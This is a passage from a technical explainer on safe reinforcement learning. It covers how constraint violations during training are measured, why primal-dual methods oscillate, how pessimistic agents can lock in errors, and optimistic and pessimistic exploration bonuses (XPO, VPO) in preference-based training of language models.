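The alternating run breaks the limit in half its episodes, but in the signed sum a shortfall of 25 in the next episode cancels each excess of 25. Its final cost depends on when training stops, and would have been 50 one episode earlier. The run in the last row passes on final cost, cost rate and signed sum, even though it spent a hundred episodes at eight times the limit.

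When all episodes have the same length, the cost rate is at most d/H exactly when the signed sum is at most zero, so episodes below the limit can offset those above it here too. Ray and colleagues concede that a wildly oscillating run can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and that a much longer run can average away early harm. Another thousand episodes, each with a cost of 5, would cut the last run's cost rate to about 0.015, while the sum of its positive parts would stay at 17,500.

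Summing only the positive parts stops safe episodes from cancelling out unsafe ones, but C_k is still an expected cost, so a policy with rare disasters can add nothing to the sum if its expected cost stays within the limit.

### Why penalty methods swing back and forth

Real algorithms do alternate in this way. Most deep reinforcement learning methods for constrained problems are Lagrangian, or "primal-dual", which means that they turn the limit into a price. The agent maximizes

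reward − λ·(cost − d)

and after each episode the algorithm adjusts the price λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(C_k − d))

where η is a small step size. The price rises after an episode over the limit and falls after one under it.

A robot crossing a room can move fast or slowly at each step. Moving fast all the way gives a reward of 10 and a cost of 50, and moving slowly all the way gives a reward of 5 and no cost. With a cost limit of 25, the best policy is to move fast half the time, for a reward of 7.5. Moving fast has the higher Lagrangian score when λ is below 0.1, and moving slowly does when λ is above 0.1, so no value of λ makes the half-and-half policy strictly best. Suppose λ starts at 0.09 and η = 0.001. The robot moves fast, the cost is 50, and λ rises to 0.115. In the next episode the robot moves slowly, the cost is 0, and λ falls back to 0.09. This cycle repeats forever, and the signed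 sum of violations is zero after every second episode.

When an algorithm changes its policy gradually, its costs swing more slowly but can still overshoot. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, found in simulations that a larger step size made the costs swing faster, and that no step size made the swings smaller.

Many older guarantees for these methods apply to a mixture policy, drawn at random from all the policies used in training. The robot's mixture has an expected cost of 25, as the theorem guarantees. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, object that a safety-critical system is deployed with one policy, which should itself meet the limit.

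### Guarantees without cancellation

Weak regret refers to the signed sums of lost reward and excess cost, and strong regret to the sums of only their positive parts. In 2024, Müller and colleagues gave the first proof that an efficient primal-dual algorithm can keep its strong regret sublinear in an unknown environment. Their algorithm does this by adding two terms to the Lagrangian, a bonus for randomness in the agent's choices and a penalty that pulls λ towards zero, both weighted by a small number τ.

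In the robot's case, the bonus makes a mixture of hurrying and creeping strictly best, and the proportions shift smoothly as λ changes. With a suitable τ and the same starting point, the expected cost falls from about 31 to 27 to 26, then settles slightly above 25. The remaining excess is τ·λ, because a small excess cost in every episode has to offset the pull on λ toward zero. Müller and colleagues therefore use a smaller τ when there are more episodes.

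They prove that, with high probability, the strong regret for both reward and cost grows no faster than K^0.93 in the number of episodes K, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the problem. The number of episodes that exceed the limit by more than ε is then at most on the order of K^0.93/ε, so their share shrinks towards zero as K grows. A weak-regret bound doesn't guarantee this, because a run that alternates between safe and unsafe episodes can satisfy it even though half its episodes are unsafe.

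The bound on the average excess shrinks very slowly, however, and takes about 20,000 times as many episodes to halve. The theorem covers only problems with small, finite sets of states and actions. It also guarantees safety in most episodes but not all, because the algorithm, unlike OptPess-LP and DOPE, doesn't start from a known safe policy.

Their simulations used a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps, in which reward and safety conflicted. The ordinary primal-dual algorithm kept breaking the safety limit throughout, while the modified one's swings died down. The modified algorithm had lower strong regret, but the ordinary one had lower weak regret.

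Zuo, Wang and He (2026) go further in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, tightens the safety limit by a margin that starts large and shrinks as t^(−1/6) by episode t. The margin must shrink no faster than any source of error, including the small excess that the pull on λ leaves behind. An episode adds nothing to the violations once the margin covers all its errors. The total of positive parts therefore stays nearly constant, growing at most logarithmically with the number of episodes. The constant bound by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, let cautious episodes offset unsafe ones.

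The tradeoff is a strong reward regret of order K^(5/6), compared with √K for algorithms that guarantee only an averaged policy. The "nearly constant" violation bound also includes a large constant, because the proof allows the maximum possible violation during an initial stretch of episodes. For episodes of five steps, that stretch is on the order of two million episodes, before counting logarithmic factors and the number of states and actions.

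Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random problems with 20 states, multiplying the theoretical margin by 0.00001 because the full margin was too conservative. With this setting, FlexDOME kept violations near zero, while an ordinary primal-dual method and the best earlier algorithm of this type both oscillated and kept adding violations. When the limit was fixed, FlexDOME earned slightly less reward than the earlier algorithm. These results are good evidence that a shrinking margin works in small problems, but the theorem's guarantee does not apply to a margin 100,000 times smaller than the one it requires.

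### What final scores conceal

Theorems about tables of states don't show how much counting violations during training matters for neural networks. In 2019, Ray and colleagues provided early evidence by comparing PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores safety costs, with a Lagrangian version of it on 18 Safety Gym environments. At the end of training, the Lagrangian version's cost above the limit was 2.6 per cent of PPO's. Its cost rate over all of training was 24.5 per cent of PPO's. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since the first counts only cost above the limit and the second counts all cost, but the first alone would make safety look almost solved.

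Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, offer a more direct test. CRAX is a set of eight simulated robot tasks that runs fast enough on a graphics processor to make long training runs cheap. Its measure of violations during training is

average over training of max(C(t) − d, 0) / d

where C(t) is the cost per episode after t steps. This is the sum of positive parts, rescaled so that zero means the method stayed within the limit throughout and 1 means that its average excess equalled the whole budget. The limit was 25, and each method trained for 500 million steps with ten random seeds.

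On the task called Humanoid Velocity, a simulated humanoid earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit, here 1.41 metres per second. Tomilin and colleagues measured the training violations of four methods at the easiest level:

| Method | Final reward | Final cost | Exceeded the limit during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 2,443 | 12.0 | yes |
| PPOPID | 2,416 | 14.3 | yes |
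| P3O | 1,626 | 19.3 | yes, by more than 25 on average |
| FOCOPS | 228 | 3.1 | no |

All four methods met the limit by the end of training, but only FOCOPS stayed within it throughout, and it barely learned to move. PPO, which ignores the limit, earned a reward of 5,376 with a cost of 1,153. A final score therefore leaves out the harm done during training, but an agent that does almost nothing can get a perfect score if only training violations are counted.

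For this reason, Tomilin and colleagues also report how quickly each method earns reward. P3O had the highest average speed score across the eight tasks, 0.59 out of 1, but also the most violations on every task but one. PPOLag and PPOPID finished almost level on Humanoid Velocity, but PPOPID had fewer violations on every task where either method had any. PPOPID adjusts the penalty weight λ with a controller designed to reduce the overshoot that made the robot alternate between hurrying and creeping.

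Violations also depend on the task. In two of the eight tasks, none of the four methods ever exceeded the limit, because even PPO ended within it. In Point Push and Point Circle, where a robot moves around an arena with forbidden areas, all four exceeded it noticeably. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the agent must discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid that behaviour.

CRAX's measure may still understate violations. CRAX logs costs once every million steps, or about 500 episodes of Humanoid Velocity, so episodes above and below the limit within one interval may cancel out.

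### How long a violation lasts

The measures described so far all add up the cost of an episode and ignore how the unsafe steps are spread within it. A measure from 2024, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), takes the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode and averages it over episodes. Suppose two robots each spend 25 steps of an episode in a forbidden area. One enters it 25 separate times, for one step each, and the other drives in and stays there for 25 steps. Their costs are identical, but the longest run is 1 for the first robot and 25 for the second.

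EMCC therefore separates occasional lapses from prolonged ones. It suits harms that build up with exposure, such as a motor that overheats if it stays overloaded. It gives little information about harms that happen in an instant, because a fatal collision that lasts one step has a run of 1. EMCC also doesn't measure how often lapses occur, so it works best alongside the total cost.

### Simulated and real harm

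The case for counting only the final policy's violations is strongest in a simulator, where a humanoid that breaks the speed limit hurts nobody and its violations are useful data. If only the finished policy will be deployed, the only downside of training is the computing time it takes, so avoiding simulated accidents isn't worth ending up with a worse policy.

Tomilin and colleagues tested an extreme version of this approach on their hardest tasks. They trained PPO without a safety limit for the first half of the training steps, then continued training its policy with a safe algorithm. In a walking task with hazards on the path, this worked better than enforcing the limit from the start, which had produced overly timid policies. It made no improvement in a navigation task. In a robot arm task, every method except FOCOPS ended above the limit, apparently because a policy that had learned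 to ignore hazards was hard to correct. Training without a limit in a simulator, where violations do no harm, therefore does not always produce a better policy.

Even there, a final score should come with a record of the last part of training. If costs are still fluctuating when training stops, the reported policy may have scored well by luck.

The argument changes when the agent learns in the real world, because later caution doesn't help the people affected by an unsafe episode. Müller and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that crashes into a wall in one episode and drives too carefully in the next. Zuo and colleagues mention power grids, where repeated violations wear out equipment, and automated anaesthesia, where a few severe ones may do irreversible harm. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) release set the goal of algorithms that are safe while they learn, like a self-driving car that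 learns to avoid accidents without having any. Ray and colleagues expected more training to move to the real world, since simulators of human behaviour are hard to build.

For repairable damage, the sum of positive parts is a sensible standard because it grows with both the number and the size of the violations. For irreparable damage, only a standard that allows no violations in any episode is strict enough, and it should apply to the actual cost of each episode, not just the expected cost.

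A perfect training record can also be misleading if a shield or filter produced it and the policy will later run without one. *Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by computing, for each proposed action, how much more dangerous the next state would have been without the filter's correction. It calls the difference an "imaginary cost", and the learner must reduce the highest imaginary cost in each episode to zero. A policy that starts from a safe state and has no imaginary cost under the filter also commits no violations without it, because the filter would never have changed its actions.

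That proof assumes a deterministic world and a simulator that predicts it without error during training. A team with such a simulator could do the dangerous part of the learning inside it. Without one, the practical test is to run the trained policy with the filter off, where its mistakes can do little damage.

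## Whether a pessimistic agent can discover that it is wrong

Counts of violations during or after training don't show when an agent avoids a good option because it underrates that option, since avoiding it breaks no limit. Unlike an optimistic agent's overestimate, this error can last as long as the agent runs, even in an environment that doesn't change.

Take the two options again, where A averaged 0.60 over 100 trials and B averaged 0.55 over 4. Suppose A's true mean is 0.60 and B's is 0.8, so B's four trials were unlucky. LCB still picks A in every round and earns 0.2 less per round on average than it would with B, or 200 less over 1,000 rounds. UCB picks B and stays with it, because B's upper bound can't fall below 0.8 as long as its confidence interval contains its true mean, and A's upper bound is 0.736.

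A few forced trials would correct the error. If someone made the agent try B and every trial gave 0.8, B's lower end would pass A's after 18 trials, and LCB would then choose B on its own. After 1,000 rounds on A, A's lower end has risen to 0.559, and B would need 36 trials to pass it. The number needed never exceeds 52 if A's average holds, because A's lower end then can't rise above 0.60. Without the forced trials, the loss grows for as long as the agent runs.

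### The hot stove effect

People and organizations show the same pattern. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) attributes their often seeming averse to risk and change to how they learn, rather than to temperament or culture, the usual explanations. Learners repeat what has worked, so they gather little more information about anything that started badly. Denrell and March called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never again sat on any stove lid, hot or cold.

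*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows with a small model that the effect doesn't require complete avoidance. A learner samples an option twice, drawing rewards from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the first two rewards average above 0, the learner takes ten more samples. Otherwise, it takes only one more. It then averages all the rewards.

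If the first two rewards average +1, the learner collects ten more, which have an expected value of zero, so the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, it collects only one more, and the expected final average is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but the error from a bad start shrinks less because fewer new rewards follow it. Over many learners, the mean final average is −0.141, and 58.7 per cent of them end up below the true value.

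The bias comes from letting early results decide how much more data to collect, not from averaging the data, since a plain average is unbiased when the sample size is fixed. Denrell proves that the bias appears for any distribution of rewards, provided that a better start always leads to a larger second sample. It is larger when rewards are noisier and fades as the samples grow.

A Bayesian learner, who gives small samples less weight, avoids only part of the problem. Across many such learners, beliefs average to the prior mean, as they should. But if the rewards and the prior are both normal, more than half of the learners end up below that mean, balanced by a minority who end up further above it.

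So an agent can underrate the options it has tried least even if it isn't pessimistic. UCB's averages also tend to be too low, because UCB too returns more often to options that did well. But UCB's bonus offsets this until it gathers more trials, whereas LCB's penalty makes the underestimate worse.

Denrell reports good experimental support for the effect in individuals. Psychologists have used it to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are, and finance researchers have used it to explain how much risk executives take. It also affects online reviews. If shoppers avoid badly reviewed products, those products collect few new reviews, and the bad reviews stay prominent.

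### Beliefs that confirm themselves

Economists use "ambiguity" for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, and "ambiguity aversion" for a preference for risks with known probabilities. An extremely ambiguity-averse person judges each option by its worst case, which is pessimism as defined here. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) studies what such people end up doing when they play the same game many times against changing opponents. It analyzes self-confirming equilibria, which are stable situations in which all players do what is best given their beliefs and observe nothing that contradicts those beliefs. A player can still be wrong about the options they never choose.

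In their example, a player can take a fixed payment, say 1.2, or play one of two games that involve guessing whether the opponent plays heads or tails. The low-stakes game pays 2 for a correct guess and 1 for a wrong one, while the high-stakes game pays 4 or 0. Half of the opponents play heads, so the low-stakes game is worth 1.5 on average and the high-stakes game is worth 2.

A player without ambiguity aversion assigns some probability to heads in the high-stakes game and expects at least 2 from guessing the likelier side, so the player always ends up in that game. A worst-case player who has always taken the fixed payment of 1.2 knows nothing about the opponents, who might all play heads or all play tails, so any guess could be wrong every time. The worst case is 1 in the low-stakes game and 0 in the high-stakes game, so the player keeps taking the payment and learns nothing. A worst-case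 player who has played the low-stakes game for years knows that it averages 1.5, but still knows nothing about the high-stakes game and avoids it.

Battigalli and colleagues prove that the set of self-confirming equilibria grows with ambiguity aversion, as long as players can see their own payoffs. Any pattern of play that can persist among less averse players can also persist among more averse ones, and greater aversion makes new patterns possible. The proof resembles the comparison of A and B, in that long experience settles the value of the familiar option whatever the player's attitude to ambiguity, while the value of an untested option falls as aversion rises.

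Even a worst-case player should prefer the high-stakes game to the fixed payment if it can choose its guess by tossing a coin, because a random guess averages 2 whatever the opponents do. Battigalli and colleagues agree, but point out that the player must be unable to back out. Once the coin has landed on heads, the worst case of guessing heads is 0 again. The toss also works only because the risks of the two guesses cancel. In the bandit they don't, so a toss between A and B has a worst case halfway between their lower ends, which is still below A's.

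They also conjecture that ambiguity-averse players stop experimenting sooner because they tend to avoid the choices worth experimenting with. *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2022), written later with the economist Thomas Sargent, applies the idea to a single decision-maker facing a recurring problem, with monetary policy as the case, which shows that the trap can arise without opponents.

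### When the pessimist's advantage runs out

How much a locked-in error costs depends on how long the agent keeps choosing. For a single decision from fixed data, UCB and LCB tie in the worst case against the best option, and LCB does better against the logging policy. Sentenac and colleagues follow both rules as the number of rounds T grows. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds for the running example, with 100 records of A and 4 of B, are:

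| Rounds T | UCB's loss against the best option | LCB's loss against the best option | UCB's loss against the logging policy | LCB's loss against the logging policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 104 | 14 | 52 | 14 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 5,000 | 141 | 1,154 |

LCB's losses grow in proportion to T because it may never learn anything new, while UCB's grow only as √T. Once the agent has played about as many rounds as the dataset has records, LCB has lost most of its advantage over UCB in losses measured against the logging policy. Over long runs, UCB is better on both measures. If the dataset covers all options equally, UCB's bounds are at least as good as LCB's from the first round.

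Sentenac and colleagues prove that LCB's loss can grow linearly with the number of rounds, using an example much like option B. The best option pays 1.0 on average, with noise of standard deviation 1, but has the fewest records, say 4. A second option always pays 0.5, and the others pay nothing. There is at least a 15 per cent chance that the four records average less than 0.5, in which case LCB picks the second option in the first round. Each further trial leaves that option's average at 0.5 and raises its lower bound, so the agent never tries the best option. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.075 per round forever, and in fact more, because LCB can also get stuck when the four records average somewhat more than 0.5.

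### A budget for trials

A pessimistic agent could begin with an option it knows well and try others only when its earnings so far can cover the possible loss. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduced this idea with a fictional company, Zonlex, which wants to test new versions of its website without falling more than 10 per cent below its current revenue at any time. Suppose the current version earns a known 0.6 per round. The company must then average at least 0.54 per round, so each round with the current version adds 0.06 to its surplus. An untested version might earn nothing and reduce the surplus by 0.54, so the company needs nine rounds with the current version before it can safely try a new one for one round.

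Conservative UCB lets UCB propose an option each round. It then computes how low the budget could be if the agent tried that option, using the lower end of the range for every uncertain value. If the result is not negative, the agent tries the option, and otherwise it plays the default. As an option does well, its lower end rises, so trying it uses up less of the budget. Once the lower end is above 0.54, trying the option adds to the budget.

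The simpler plan is to save up reward first and explore afterwards, but this multiplies the regret by a factor that grows as the permitted shortfall shrinks. Conservative UCB only adds a fixed term to UCB's regret, and Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid such a term.

The budget idea is harder to apply when actions affect later states. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that returning to the default policy may not increase the budget immediately. The agent may first have to get back to the states where that policy earns high rewards.

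Sentenac and colleagues' algorithm, OTO (offline-to-online), adapts the budget to an agent that starts with a dataset. It doesn't need a designated default because it falls back on LCB's choice. The algorithm first computes two numbers from the dataset. The first, β, is twice the average half-width of the options, weighted by their shares of the records. The second, γ, is a modest standard for the reward per round:

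γ = (highest lower end at the start) − α·β

where α is a number the designer sets. Before each round, the algorithm adds up

1. the current lower end minus γ, for every earlier round in which it played UCB's choice;
2. the lower end of UCB's present choice minus γ;
3. α·β for every earlier round in which it played LCB's choice, and for every round still to come.

If the total is positive, the agent plays UCB's choice. Otherwise, it plays LCB's. The third item works because a round with LCB's choice beats the standard γ by at least α·β. Unlike Zonlex, the agent can also count on future savings, provided that enough rounds remain to make them.

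In the running example with δ = 0.05 and α = 0.2, β is 0.313 and γ is 0.402. The result depends on the number of rounds and on B's true mean, here assuming that every new trial of B gives exactly that mean:

| Rounds | B's true mean | What OTO does | Total reward compared with always playing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | any | never tries B | no difference |
| 50 | 0.4 | tries B 7 times, then stays with A | 1.4 lower |
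| 50 | 0.8 | plays B in every round | 10 higher |

With five rounds, one trial of B could fall 0.53 short of the standard, and the other four rounds would make up only 0.25, so the agent can't safely try B. With fifty rounds, the other rounds can make up enough for it to start. Good results then raise the lower end of B's estimated range, which allows more trials, while bad results use up the remaining margin.

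OTO has two guarantees, which hold together with high probability if δ is small enough for the number of rounds. Its loss against the logging policy after t rounds is at most (1 + α)·β·t, compared with a bound of β·t for LCB. Its loss against the best option is at most about UCB's bound plus

12K·log(K/δ) / (α·β)

A large α loosens the budget and makes the algorithm behave like UCB. A small α strengthens the first guarantee and weakens the second, and at α = 0 the budget is never positive, so the algorithm is LCB. In the example, the extra term is about 1,400, which is more than the agent could lose in a thousand rounds, so the second guarantee gives no useful bound for short runs.

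The experiments are more encouraging than the constants. Sentenac and colleagues simulated 20 options, with 200 records for each of the first ten and none for the rest. When the recorded options were the best, LCB did better than UCB over both 200 and 2,000 rounds. When one unrecorded option was the best, LCB still did better over 200 rounds, but UCB did better over 2,000. OTO began by exploring in all four cases, then returned to LCB in the three where LCB was better and kept exploring in the fourth. If the number of rounds is unknown, OTO starts with an estimate of two and doubles it whenever those rounds run out, which loses some reward.

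They also tested the algorithms on the advertising records described earlier, where a biased log had made inferior models look good. When one of the new models really was better than the old one, LCB earned more over 3,000 rounds and UCB earned more over 300,000. When all the new models were worse, LCB earned more at both lengths. OTO came close to the better of the two each time, and with α at 0.3 or 1 it nearly matched LCB in the second setting.

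### A fear response that fades

Neuroscientists have tested a similar idea on simulated animals. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, start from the observation that the brain has a separate system for learning fear. One part of their agent learns the value of each action, combining rewards and punishments. The other learns only how much punishment to expect in each place and pushes the agent to withdraw. A weight ω between 0 and 1 sets the influence of the second part.

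The agent had to cross a grid with painful squares to reach a reward. When ω was fixed at 0.5 or less, raising it reduced pain but increased the number of steps. At 0.9, the agent did badly on both pain and steps because it avoided so much that it rarely found the goal. In a T-shaped maze with a small reward on one side and a large one behind painful squares, a high fixed ω kept the agent from learning the value of the route to the large reward, much as LCB never learns about B.

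Mahajan and colleagues then let ω vary with a running average of the agent's prediction errors. The agent was cautious while these errors were large, and ω fell to 0.42 as it learned. ω fell no further because 10 per cent of the agent's moves went astray at random. Over 1,000 episodes this agent suffered almost as little pain as the one with ω fixed at 0.5, and it needed far fewer steps.

This fear fades differently from LCB's penalty. The penalty on B shrinks only when the agent tries B, but ω falls when the agent's overall experience becomes predictable, so the agent can lose its caution about a place without returning to it. That helps an agent that has overreacted to one bad episode but is dangerous if the place is harmful. The simulated fear also attaches to places that have already hurt the agent, whereas LCB avoids options merely because it lacks data on them.

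The evidence from people is weaker. In a virtual-reality task, 28 participants decided whether to touch or withdraw from jellyfish that could give a mild electric shock. A model with a flexible ω fitted their choices and reaction times better than one with a fixed ω, but direct measures of their behaviour showed no statistically significant effect. Mahajan and colleagues also acknowledge that a single system that is more sensitive to punishment might behave similarly.

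### How a pessimist can escape its error

To escape lock-in, an agent needs information that its own cautious choices don't produce. The simplest source is outside data. Battigalli and colleagues prove that if what players observe doesn't depend on what they choose, then in every self-confirming equilibrium each player's choice is in fact best, given how the others play. For example, a nervous investor who never buys a share can still see its price every day. In the running example, between 18 and 52 good trials of B by somebody else would be enough, if the agent's situation is the same as theirs.

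A mentor can supply those trials when it acts in the agent's place. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent learns from the results of its mentor's actions, so if the mentor regularly chooses B, the agent will learn that B is good. This doesn't work if the mentor avoids B for the same reasons the agent does. The agent also defers to the mentor less often over time, so it may never learn about actions the mentor rarely takes.

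The agent can also learn about an untried option from safe ones, if their rewards are related. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), each option has known features, and the same unknown weights determine how those features affect every option's reward. Suppose a company has often shown two safe advertisements, one with a picture and one with a discount. It can then estimate what the picture and the discount each contribute, and predict the result of an advertisement with both before showing it. SafeOpt similarly used a good score at one setting to certify neighbouring settings as safe.

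A budget works without other people or similar options, so it is the most general remedy for ordinary losses. But it limits the total reward lost, and one trial of a trap could wipe out all the rewards that were meant to make up for it. An agent that suspects a trap therefore has to rely on the other three sources. Without them, it will avoid B forever, even if B is its best option.

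## Optimism and pessimism in training language models from preferences

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can answer a question in an enormous number of ways and has tried almost none of them, so nearly every possible answer is an option like B. After a model has learned to write from a large body of text, developers usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Pessimism can help when developers work from a fixed set of judgements, and optimism can help when they collect new ones as they go.

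### From comparisons to a policy

Raters see a question and two answers, and choose the better one. Developers usually assume that each answer y has a hidden reward r(y), and that

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁)))

An answer that scores one point higher than another wins 73 per cent of their comparisons, and one that scores three points higher wins 95 per cent. Developers then train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Only differences in reward affect the choices, so adding 10 points to every answer to a question changes nothing. A dispute about exploration, described below, depends on this fact.

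The language model is the policy, written π, and it gives answer y with probability π(y). Training it to maximize the fitted reward alone would let it drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage:

J(r, π) = expected reward of π − β·KL(π, π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own answers, and β sets how much a departure costs. The best policy for a given r has a simple form:

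π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1, and B is one point better. With β = 1, the best policy gives B with probability 0.23. With β = 0.2, it gives B with probability 0.94.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, skips the reward model by solving this formula for the reward:

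r(y) = β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z

Z is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels when the raters compare them. The policy's own probabilities then predict the raters' choices, and DPO adjusts the policy until its predictions fit those choices.

Neither procedure accounts for errors in the fitted reward. With a fixed set of comparisons, ignoring these errors can lead to the selection bias described earlier. When training collects new comparisons, raters can correct the errors, but only if the model tries the odd answers.

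### How long passive sampling can take

Most online methods rely on chance for this. They draw two answers from the current policy, have raters compare them and retrain. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can fail for a very long time. In a problem with only two answers, and for any β below about 0.087, there is a reference model for which online DPO stays at least 1/8 of a point short of the best result for

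½·exp(1/(8β))

rounds, with a probability that doesn't shrink as β does. That is 134,000 rounds for β = 0.01, and 36 billion for β = 0.005.

For example, suppose β is 0.01 and the reference model gives the better answer once in 268,000 tries. If that answer is worth one point more, always giving it incurs a penalty of 0.01 × log(268,000), or 0.125, so the ideal policy gives it almost every time. But a model that draws two answers per round at the reference model's rates has a 37 per cent chance of never producing it in 134,000 rounds. Until it does, the raters only compare the common answer with itself, so the model can't learn that the other answer is better. A pessimistic agent can get stuck in the same way, but nothing in this model's training is pessimistic.

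Their remedy, XPO, changes one line of DPO. In each round, the raters compare an answer from the current policy with an answer from the reference model. The training loss, which the algorithm minimizes, gains a term:

α·[log π(y′₁) + log π(y′₂) + …]

where y′₁, y′₂ and so on are the reference model's answers so far. Training therefore lowers the probability of answers that the reference model already gives, and this leaves more for the rest. Xie and colleagues prove that XPO approaches the best policy even if the initial model rarely gives good answers, under standard conditions on how hard the problem is to explore. In their small 2024 experiment, XPO matched versions of DPO without this term while using significantly fewer comparisons.

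### One sign for both rules

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, derive a similar term from the general recipe for optimism, and obtain pessimism by flipping a sign. Confidence intervals are impractical for a network the size of a language model, so their method, VPO, biases the reward estimate directly. Let ℓ(r) measure how badly a reward function r fits the raters' choices. Let J*(r) be the highest value of J(r, π) that any policy could reach if r were true. VPO picks the r that minimizes

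ℓ(r) − s·α·J*(r)

where s is +1 for optimism and −1 for pessimism, and α sets the strength. With s = +1, VPO prefers, among reward functions that fit about equally well, the one that promises the most. An ordinary optimist picks the most favourable environment inside a confidence set, and VPO replaces the edge of that set with a price for fitting badly. With s = −1, Cen and colleagues prove that the resulting policy has the best worst case, where reward functions that fit the data poorly count for less.

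There is an obstacle. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the fit unchanged and raises J* by that constant, so the optimistic version could raise J* forever without learning anything. Cen and colleagues prevent this by fixing a *calibration policy*, π_cal, and requiring its average reward to be zero. The bonus then follows in three steps:

1. For the best policy under r, the quantity r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equals β·log Z, whatever the answer y.
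2. J*(r) is the average of that quantity over the policy's own answers, so J*(r) = β·log Z.
3. Because the quantity is the same for every answer, averaging it over the calibration policy's answers gives the same result. The reward part averages to zero, which leaves J*(r) = −β × (average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over π_cal's answers).

Putting this into DPO gives a loss that involves only the policy:

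DPO loss + s·α·β × (average of log π(y) over π_cal's answers)

Optimism moves the policy away from the calibration answers, and pessimism moves it toward them. If the calibration policy is the reference model, the optimistic version has the same kind of term as XPO. In the two-answer example with β = 1, J* is 0 when the policy equals the reference, 0.37 when it splits evenly between A and B, and 1.76 when it answers B 90% of the time.

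Cen and colleagues tested optimistic and pessimistic versions of VPO in 2024. With fixed data, they trained three models on multiple-choice science questions. DPO's accuracy dropped markedly after 1,000 training steps, while pessimistic VPO kept its accuracy. With data that grew during training, they trained a small model to summarize posts. Optimistic VPO's results fluctuated more than online DPO's but were better by the end. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat answers, VPO had a win rate of 22.5 per cent after one round of training, compared with 20.5 per cent for DPO. After three rounds, both had a win rate of 22.2 per cent. The VPO figures come from the better of two training variants, which favours VPO slightly.

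VPO's regret bound is weaker than its growth rate suggests. For rewards that are linear in known features, the bound grows as √T over T rounds, but it is multiplied by exp(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the reward function's parameters. With C = 1 and β = 0.1, the β used for summaries, that factor is about 163,000. Even with a single feature, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on average regret falls below 1 only after about 26 billion rounds. *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* argues that every earlier online method, exploratory or not, needs a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The problem is worst for questions with objectively correct answers, where raters strongly favour one answer. The paper's proposed algorithm needs a number of comparisons that grows only polynomially with that range.

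### The objection that the bonus does nothing

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that bonuses built on J* don't produce optimism at all. Their proof for the usual KL penalty is short. J*(r) can also be written as

β·log(average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference model's answers)

They then replace r(y) with DPO's expression for it, leaving out the constant β·log Z. This turns exp(r(y)/β) into π(y)/π_ref(y). The average of that ratio over the reference model's answers is the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the bonus is zero for every policy, and training with it is ordinary DPO.

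With other penalties, the bonus is worse because it discourages the exploration it is meant to encourage. Forward KL, for example, swaps the two policies in the divergence and averages over the reference model's answers. Under this penalty the bonus becomes, up to constants, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over those answers. This average is highest when the policy equals the reference, so the bonus pulls the policy toward the reference. VPO uses the same term for pessimism when the reference is the calibration policy. Li and colleagues prove that the pull toward the reference occurs for a wide family of penalties.

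In theory, VPO's calibration avoids this objection. Leaving out β·log Z is equivalent to adding a constant to the rewards that makes J* zero for every policy. VPO instead adds the constant that gives the calibration policy an average reward of zero, so J* depends on the policy. This choice assumes nothing about the world, because the raters' comparisons can't determine the constant.

Using the reference as the calibration policy also works for other penalties. The reference then scores exactly 0, since its average reward is 0 and it incurs no penalty. J* is the highest score of any policy, so it can't be negative, and it is 0 only if the reference is already the best policy. A calibrated bonus therefore rewards moving away from the reference under any of these penalties, although the formula may be less convenient than VPO's. Li and colleagues refute only the uncalibrated bonus.

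Li and colleagues also object that VPO's online experiments use the answers that raters rejected as the calibration set, since these need not have an average reward of zero. Shifting the rewards would fix this for any fixed set of answers. The larger problem is that Cen and colleagues' theorem requires a calibration policy that is fixed and independent of the algorithm, whereas the rejected answers come from the model and change as it learns. The regret bound therefore doesn't cover the method used in the experiments. Li and colleagues still count the loss that VPO minimizes in practice as a special case of their own bonus, so the two groups disagree more about the derivation than about the algorithm.

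### What the corrected bonus achieved

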